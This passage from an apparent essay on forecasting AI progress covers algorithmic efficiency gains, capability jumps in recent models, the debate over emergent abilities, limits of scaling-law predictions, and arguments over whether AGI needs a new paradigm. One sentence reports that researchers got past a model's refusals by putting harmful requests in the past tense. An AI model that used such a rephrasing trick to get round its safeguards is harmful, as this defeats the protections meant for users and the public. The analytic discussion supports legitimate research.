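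Independence is also a strong assumption, because AI inventions depend on the same chips, funding and researchers, and a shortage could hold back all of them at once. If the correlation between any two inventions' contributions is 0.25, the relative spread never falls below half of c, however many inventions there are. Averaging also can't correct a wrong estimate of the average rate, because that error affects every year of the forecast in the same direction.

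Some older evidence also points to many small steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 review by Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

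### One invention behind most of the gains

Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient in 2023 as in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

The researchers first took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the computation. Together, the newer components they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. The gains therefore overlapped, and treating them as independent would have exaggerated progress.

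Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different scales. The older one, the LSTM, processes text in sequence and carries forward a summary of what came before. The transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and used in today's language models, can compare all parts of a text directly. It needed about one eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high error, and one twenty-ninth to reach a lower error that required more training. The researchers extended the fitted curves to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, which was less than the leading models used, and estimated that the transformer was 352 times as efficient at that scale.

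A second gain came from how developers divided computation between larger models and more training text. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers had been using too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else they counted was worth 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400:

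| Source of the gain | Factor by 2023 | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other inventions | 2.6 | 12% |

With these shares, the relative spread is about 0.74 times c, which is larger than two equal inventions would give. By this calculation, averaging over many inventions cannot explain why progress in efficiency looked smooth.

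Growing computation can turn a single invention into years of smooth progress on a chart. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, and the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. A current type of transformer therefore becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at about twofold. So a smooth curve is poor evidence that inventions arrive steadily.

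These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models in 2023. The two main inventions still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the difference between the curves by 25% either way, but better-tuned LSTMs might narrow that difference further. The researchers also didn't test the quality of training text, which may explain part of the remaining gap between their total and 22,000. The exact share of 72% is doubtful, but the finding that a few inventions dominated seems more secure.

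If gains depend on scale, a sudden invention may not cause a sudden improvement. Economists often write an AI's capability C as the product of algorithm quality A and training computation T:

C = A · T

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this formula is wrong for AI because past algorithmic gains were greater at large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough computation to use them. A leap in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers built more computing capacity, whereas under the product formula the full effect would be immediate.

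Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Researchers could therefore have already published something as important as the transformer without knowing it, because nobody has tested it on a large model.

### Testing recent models for jumps

The same calculation works on recent AI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, in September. Astra scored about 5 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, the expected gain was about 5.5 points, so Astra was about two weeks behind the trend. It was not a sudden jump on this index, although its results in mathematics were impressive.

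Almost no jump in a field that moves this fast would meet AI Impacts' thresholds. A moderate discontinuity on Epoch's index would have to be at least 150 points, and GPT-4 and Astra are only about 40 points apart. Even reasoning models fall far short. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, so that is about 11 months of progress. A one-year jump in AI would matter a great deal, but AI Impacts' study did not count jumps that small.

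Scores on ARC-AGI-3 look much more like a jump. This benchmark is a set of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The test was new, so there was no earlier rate to compare with the first part of this rise. By September there were two earlier scores, the minimum for AI Impacts' method. Measured in percentage points, progress was about three times as fast after July as before, which put Astra roughly three months ahead of the trend. Measured in odds, which suit a score with a ceiling better, the pace was almost constant, and the odds doubled about one and a half times a month. Whether Astra jumped therefore depends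 on the scale, and three scores are too few to show which scale is right.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra.

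Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is another candidate for a sudden jump. METR estimated that it had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 about two months earlier. A rise from 12 to 16 hours is less than half a doubling, which is about what the trend predicted. But 16 hours was the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure, so the true figure could be much higher.

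The horizon at 80% success is a clearer measure because it was still within the range of the tasks. It rose from 1.5 hours to about three, or one doubling. With horizons doubling every four months, that would be a jump of at most four months' progress, even if no time had passed between the two models. The evidence therefore supports at most a small jump in general ability, though Mythos may have been a larger jump in particular skills. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that progress on its hacking tasks has run ahead of the earlier trend this year.

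### The steeper trend since 2024

Trends can also change slope without jumping. Changes in slope seem to be common in the history of technology. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, though in 14 of those, one of the changes coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, progress in superconductors was much faster after YBCO than before it.

AI progress appears to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The score has risen 15 points a year since then, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. The change came a few months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models may explain much of it, but the date was estimated from noisy scores and is too imprecise to establish the cause.

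METR's data show a similar change, although its size depends on where one starts counting:

| Period or estimate | Time for horizons to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026, at 80% success | 4.2 months | 7 times |
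| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times |

In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its model, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time is probably too short. About four months is a safer estimate. Two independent data sets show that progress sped up, and METR reported a further acceleration in November.

Forecasters were slow to accept the change. In early 2025, METR's researchers wrote only that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and Todd hedged between the old and new rates. That caution was reasonable at the time. If horizons start doubling every four months instead of every seven, they take more than nine months to reach twice the old trend, and a factor of two is well within METR's margin of error for a single recent model.

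But the difference compounds. After two years, horizons that double every four months have grown 64-fold, and those that double every seven months have grown about 11-fold. To catch up, the slower trend would need a sudden jump equal to 18 months of its usual progress. A forecaster who expected the slower trend and watched only for jumps would have been wrong by a factor of about six, even though no single model looked unusual.

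## Why a model's abilities are hard to predict from its training

A forecaster who gets the overall trend right can still be wrong about what the next model will be able to do. Scaling laws accurately predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, over a very wide range of model sizes. But people want to know whether a model can add, write working code or help someone build a weapon, and its accuracy at guessing text is a much less reliable guide to these abilities. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of this unreliability is real and how much comes from the way they score tests.

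### Sudden abilities in steadily improving models

The argument began with models that are now very old. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the steady fall in prediction error as models grow with abrupt gains on particular tasks. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

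A model's ability on a single task is harder to predict than its overall error. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than as an average over a season. A single task is a tiny part of all the text a model learns to predict, so the model's ability on that task can change quickly while its overall error barely changes.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples, in models with 40 million to 540 billion parameters.

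Experts can be badly wrong about why a model fails. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested training a model with a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3, because it was larger.

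Wei and colleagues warned that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models with around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit with smaller models of a different type.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University proposed that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

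chance that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but the score for whole answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this effect, since a model with 50% accuracy per token would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

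Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the models' answers but scored them by how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, and the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models got some whole answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the reported emergent abilities. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

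By the same arithmetic, the improvement in the addition example looks much less sudden. If a sum counts as right only when three digits are all right, GPT-3's scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit of under 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a large improvement, but it is spread over a nearly thirtyfold increase in model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that a model's errors on different tokens are not independent. A model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get all the digits right. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the score for whole answers equals the accuracy per token, and the scoring rule adds no jump. So the formula probably overstates the jump the rule can create on tasks where the whole answer depends on a single skill.

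### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

A jump in a model's score can matter even when the scoring method fully explains it. A bank transfer with one wrong digit out of ten is unacceptable, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In tasks like these, users need the whole answer to be correct, so a model can become useful quite suddenly while its accuracy per token rises slowly. The same is true of an agent whose errors compound over many steps.

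Smooth progress can also be hard to predict. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to reach 99% accuracy per token on 100-token answers, but it reaches 99.5%. The per-token forecast is off by only half a percentage point, but the model gets 61% of whole answers right instead of the expected 37%.

A smooth measure also requires a test, so someone has to think of the ability, write questions and record the right answers before anyone can count wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore helps with known unknowns, where people can look for early signs of an ability they already worry about, but not with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

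There is also evidence that the scoring method does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat, but they could not predict from this when the scores would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark against prediction error. Scores stayed near chance until the error fell below a certain level, and then rose. The same pattern appeared with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth. This conflicts with the result of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score on Google's LaMDA models, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

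Chance in training may explain some jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that researchers trained repeatedly with different random starting points. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training examples, the scores fell into a high group and a low group with few in between, even under a continuous measure. Suppose the chance of landing in the high group rises from 10% to 60% as models grow. The average over many runs then climbs smoothly, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once, so they would have trouble telling whether a jump was due to chance.

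*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including the variety of words a model used, changed suddenly at the same point in training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all. That seems right, though "emergent" is now used for two different things. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, while much of the newer evidence concerns changes in a single small model during training. This newer evidence shows that networks can learn abruptly, which makes surprises in large models more plausible, but it does not show how common those surprises are.

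### Forecasting scores before training

The practical question is whether anyone can predict a model's scores before training it. OpenAI made an early attempt and described it in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI forecast how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted the curve

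−average of log(pass rate) = α · C⁻ᵏ

where C is the training computation, and α and k are constants. The forecast came close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

This was an impressive result over a very long extrapolation, and it used the kind of smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended the same year. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. If a small model never solves a problem, its results give no pass rate to extrapolate from, and these are the problems on which a new ability would show up. The report also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

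One remedy is to give small models many more attempts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses PassUntil, a 2024 method that can measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, researchers can measure that ability and track how it grows. However, the method needs more attempts as the success rate falls, and it only works on tasks where a program can recognise a right answer.

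Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, measured the errors of such forecasts more systematically. He used results from models whose training computation spanned five orders of magnitude to predict scores for models with ten times more computation than those he fitted. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average, and his forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18. On a task where scores run from 25% to 100%, an 18-point error can easily be the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

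In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scale at which a model suddenly gains an ability. They took models that did no better than chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate the scale at which a model without the extra training would rise above chance. In some cases they predicted this correctly for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Training computation has grown more than fourfold a year, so this warning is useful but amounts to less than a year. The method also works only for abilities that someone can name and write examples for.

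### Why single tasks resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five families of models and twelve benchmarks to find one reason scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. As training computation grows, a model reliably gives more probability to the text of the right answer, but its score depends on whether that answer gets more probability than the wrong ones.

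Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, and that of the most tempting wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model has improved at predicting the right text, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of all the wrong answers as well.

On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other answer options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score hardly helped. Some of the same researchers had shown a year earlier that the Brier score could make jumps disappear, so removing a jump from a chart evidently does not make the next score predictable.

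*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds that scores improved along the simple curve that forecasters hope for on only 18 of them (39%). On other tasks, scores fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, stayed flat before rising sharply, or showed no visible trend.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends for three of them. One test of common sense gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular curve in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Another task seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models tested there were too similar. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to thin data than to language models themselves,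 and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could fix them.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers more favourable evidence for prediction. For tasks that small models could not do at all, the researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer. For five easier tasks, they used average accuracy. Each measure followed a single curve when plotted against the models' prediction error, even though the models differed in size and training data.

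These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The favourable study averaged over tasks and kept its methods the same throughout, while Lourie and colleagues looked at individual tasks across laboratories. Owen's errors were likewise smaller for average performance (6 points) than for individual tasks (18 points). Forecasters have decent methods for predicting the average ability of the next model built in the same way, but they do much worse at predicting particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

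### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of this work concerns pretraining, but much of the recent improvement in leading models has come from reinforcement learning. Researchers have only recently begun to look for scaling laws for reinforcement learning, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few exist. Earlier work on game-playing systems found that average rewards did not grow smoothly enough to extrapolate. Researchers instead rated each system by the least computation needed to reach its level of play, which gave a smooth curve, but this measure is hard to translate into ability.

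The most ambitious test on language models so far is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). It fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as training goes on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the share solved after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling that the model approaches, M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run and then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The final results closely matched the forecast.

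This works surprisingly well, given that the early part of an S-shaped curve contains little information about its ceiling. Take two imaginary runs that start at zero with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it after 10 units of computation, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it after 15. After two units, they are at 10.0% and 10.6%. After 100 units, they are at 55% and 78%. A forecaster can't tell them apart without very clean data or waiting until the curve bends.

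The ceiling also depended on the training method, so a curve fitted to one method does not predict what a better method will achieve. Developers change their methods often. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The result therefore shows that a company can predict how much a long run will improve its model at, say, mathematics, but it does not show what else the model will learn from that run.

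*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics, to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. For the same total computation, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the larger one, because each training step took less computation and it could be trained for more steps. Comparing the two early on would therefore have given the wrong ranking.

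Today's leading models go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but no established formula covers the two together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for pretraining ignore later training, while those for reinforcement learning take the pretrained model as given. Neither kind of law predicts how more pretraining would change the gains from reinforcement learning. The paper studies this question using models that learn chess from human games and then improve by reinforcement learning, which are much narrower than general-purpose models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the best scores that models reach after all their training, for a given amount of pretraining. These estimates give forecasters a rough upper limit, which can change as methods improve.

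### Abilities found after training

All these methods depend on researchers being able to measure what existing models can do. Sometimes they can't, because an ability stays hidden until someone finds the right way to ask for it.

The best-known case is from a 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, in which Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to a version of GPT-3. The share it solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a problem set called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. Other researchers had already obtained large gains with worked examples, but Kojima's team supplied none and did not train the model any further. The model already had the ability, but anyone who had tested it in the usual way would have reported that it could barely do such problems.

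Step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones, and Wei and colleagues count it among their emergent abilities. But a better method can also let a small model do what would otherwise take a larger one. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers directly. In other models that researchers trained to write out their working, doing so began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, since those models were trained specifically for the task. Still, it suggests that charts of ability against size partly measure how well people knew how to use the models at the time.

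The discovery of step-by-step prompting would appear as a jump on any chart of GPT-3's arithmetic performance. No scaling law could have predicted when it would happen, because it did not depend on training another model. Reasoning models now work step by step by default, so this discovery can't cause the same surprise again. Other surprises remain possible, because more computation at answer time or better software can still raise a model's abilities after training.

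This means that a single success shows a model can do a dangerous task, while a failure shows only that it failed with the questions, prompts and budget the testers used. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system can't do a given task. Safeguards can also fail in ways that are obvious only in hindsight. In one study, researchers got past a model's refusals simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

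### What developers can foresee now

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that having some idea of a model's abilities before training it would help with decisions about safety and release. Three years later, developers can predict those abilities only in part. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will appear, and that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. They also wrote that experts disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are, and that nobody yet knows whether the newer forecasting methods will help.

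A model's economic value is also hard to predict, even when its prediction error can be forecast accurately. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI discontinued it. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that further scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return.

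## Whether future systems will need a different method from language models

The methods for predicting a new model's abilities assume that developers will build it much like earlier models. Some researchers think AGI will require a new paradigm, a different basic method of building and training AI. If they are right, AGI could take decades longer than the trends suggest. It could also arrive soon and with little warning, because nobody can track the progress of a method that doesn't exist yet.

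### How large a change counts

People use "new paradigm" for anything from an extra stage of training to a machine that isn't a neural network at all. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, makes the term more precise by arranging the methods behind today's models as a family tree:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: neural networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data
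- 2017: transformers and large language models
- 2022: chatbots trained on human ratings
- 2024: models that reason at length before they answer

How well present trends apply to AGI depends on how much it will have in common with today's models. If developers build AGI from the reasoning models of 2024, the trends apply almost unchanged. If AGI shares only deep learning with today's models, developers will have replaced the transformer and perhaps the training on human text as well. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

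Reasoning models were a large advance but not a new paradigm in this sense, since developers still start from a transformer trained to predict text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, similarly distinguishes "evolutions" of the current method from paradigm shifts. It reports a fairly broad consensus that the current method is not enough for AGI. But most of the missing pieces it lists, such as better working memory and more practice at acting in interactive environments, are evolutions that large teams are already working on. So a researcher can agree that today's models fall short of AGI and still expect models developed directly from them to reach it.

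### Claims that language models will fall short

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is probably the best-known critic of language models. He thinks AGI may well come from deep learning but not from language models. In talks from 2023, he argued that their errors compound. If each token a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 10,000-token answer to be right at least half the time, e would have to be below 0.007%. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

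Results since then count heavily against this argument. Models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, and OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, but reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. Errors still accumulate, which is one reason time horizons are so much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

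LeCun also argues that a system needs a "world model", an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and that it can't get one from text. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems with world models. These systems learn from video by predicting a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing program AlphaZero, founded another company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Neither company has shown a system that beats the leading language models across a broad range of tasks, but both are young, so this is weak evidence against their methods.

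Gary Marcus is more sceptical of deep learning itself. He expects AGI to combine it with something else, and he has long favoured explicit symbols and rules. Asked in 2022 whether AI needed a new paradigm, he answered "Probably so" (Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*). That year he also listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
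- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

AI is closest to achieving the last of these, since OpenAI has released many of its recent results with proofs in Lean. Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is easier than Marcus's coding task, because the AI had a working program to copy and test against. No robot can yet cook in whatever kitchen it is put in. Marcus could also point out that today's systems somewhat resemble the combination he recommended, because they rely on exact, rule-based software such as Lean.

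A third criticism is that language models need far too much data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while leading models train on more than ten trillion. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded human games before it began to practise against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play. This gap doesn't show that language models can't reach AGI, because companies can pay for more data or have models generate it. It should matter most in fields with few examples and no automatic way to check an answer. If language models made progress in those fields with as little data as people need, that would refute the criticism.

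### Whether a model can keep learning

Critics now focus mostly on continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current systems lack it. If someone explains a subject to a language model and later starts a new conversation, the model will usually remember nothing. Developers can save notes from one conversation for the next, but the model's parameters stay the same.

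Steven Byrnes (2026), who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes are no substitute for changing a model's parameters. He imagines a network like a language model that watches another program learn an Atari game over a million rounds. Developers then freeze the network's parameters and ask it to imitate the program as it learns. To imitate it well, the network would have to work out the effects of a million changes to the program's parameters, and Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to make the changes. By the same reasoning, a model trained on human writing can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between.

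Byrnes proposes a test in which developers would train a model on text from which they had removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They would then give it linear algebra textbooks to read, without changing its parameters, and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. He predicts that the model would fail because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and he thinks the model would run out of layers before it had built up all these ideas.

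In the comments, a critic replies that a model can write down its conclusions and then read them. With L layers and T tokens of notes, it can take up to L × T sequential steps instead of L. Reinforcement learning could also train it to write explanations that suit the way it reads. Byrnes answers that the notes are another textbook, which the model must make sense of from scratch each time it produces a token. The critic concedes that current models would fail the test but thinks larger ones might pass. He adds that automating AI research may not require this much new understanding, since models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science.

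Nobody had run the test when Byrnes wrote in March 2026. Researchers could try a cheaper version with a model trained only on text from before some field existed. Developers are also looking for ways to update parameters after release. The coding company Cursor has updated its model with data from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Another commenter points to a method from Sakana AI, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes does not count Sakana's method as real continual learning, by which he means the kind that can build whole new fields of knowledge on top of one another. He also says that his argument does not rule out adding such learning to language models.

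The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can solve problems that had defeated experts, but they do not settle this dispute. In March, Byrnes could still say that models had produced no useful new concepts in mathematics. It is unclear whether that has changed, because it is difficult to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. The evidence would be clearer if mathematicians adopted a concept that a model had introduced.

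### Byrnes's scenario of a sudden new method

Byrnes thinks that a new method would bring a far more sudden change than anything language models will cause. His argument, which he set out in 2025, has four premises:

1. There is a learning method that can reach AGI and go well beyond it, because the human brain uses one.
2. Language models do not use this method and will never reach AGI.
3. The method needs little computation.
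4. Once a version of it does anything impressive, very little further research will make it superhuman.

Byrnes bases the first premise on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He believes it is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across the whole surface, that starts out knowing almost nothing. People have about 25,000 genes to specify the entire body, so the brain's design can't be enormously complicated. Yet people invented farming, mathematics and rockets without any change to that design. Critics reply that the brain looks messy wherever biologists examine it, and that Byrnes may underestimate how much detail matters. The premise still seems strong in its basic form, since brains do learn in ways that no current AI does. It is much less certain that the method is simple enough for a small team to find.

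Byrnes does not argue for the second premise at length, but he makes it testable by predicting that no language model, however much developers improve it, will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. The rapid growth of time horizons counts against the premise, though the tasks used to measure them are tidier than running a business.

For the third premise, Byrnes guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, so his guess comes to about 2×10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could do that many in about two months. He thinks a single gaming card might be enough, given more time. But if each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needed one byte of memory, the model would take up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times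 what the largest gaming cards hold. Byrnes thinks the brain's useful computations need far less memory than a count of connections suggests. His estimate depends on his own views of what the brain computes, a question on which neuroscientists disagree.

The fourth premise is the main reason the scenario is sudden. Language models got a quick start by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks that imitation also holds them back. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a long time to develop but needed little extra work to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond it. Byrnes therefore expects that going from the first clear sign that the method matters to superhuman AI will take at most 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He puts the figure implied by *AI 2027*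 at millions of person-years.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, companies would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially very profitable technologies. But he gives examples of simple ideas that people took a long time to find, such as wheels on suitcases. He also notes that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the proof might turn out to be short.

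A better objection follows Christiano's reasoning about slightly worse versions. Someone should have a partial version of the method before anyone completes it, and companies could make up for its weaknesses with more chips, more copies or more speed. Such partial versions would be useful and attract attention. Byrnes answers that progress can only be gradual if something takes a long time to fix, and he can't think of what that would be. This is a weak reply, because obstacles, like the overlooked theories Stanford describes, can exist without anyone having thought of them.

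Byrnes also considers whether language models could discover the new method themselves. He expects them to help only as ordinary research tools.

The scenario requires all four premises to be true, so its probability is lower than that of any one of them. For example, someone who gave them 95%, 50%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole scenario about 7%. A lack of visible progress toward brain-like AI would lower this figure only slightly, because in this scenario the method looks unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds.

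### How long a new method might take

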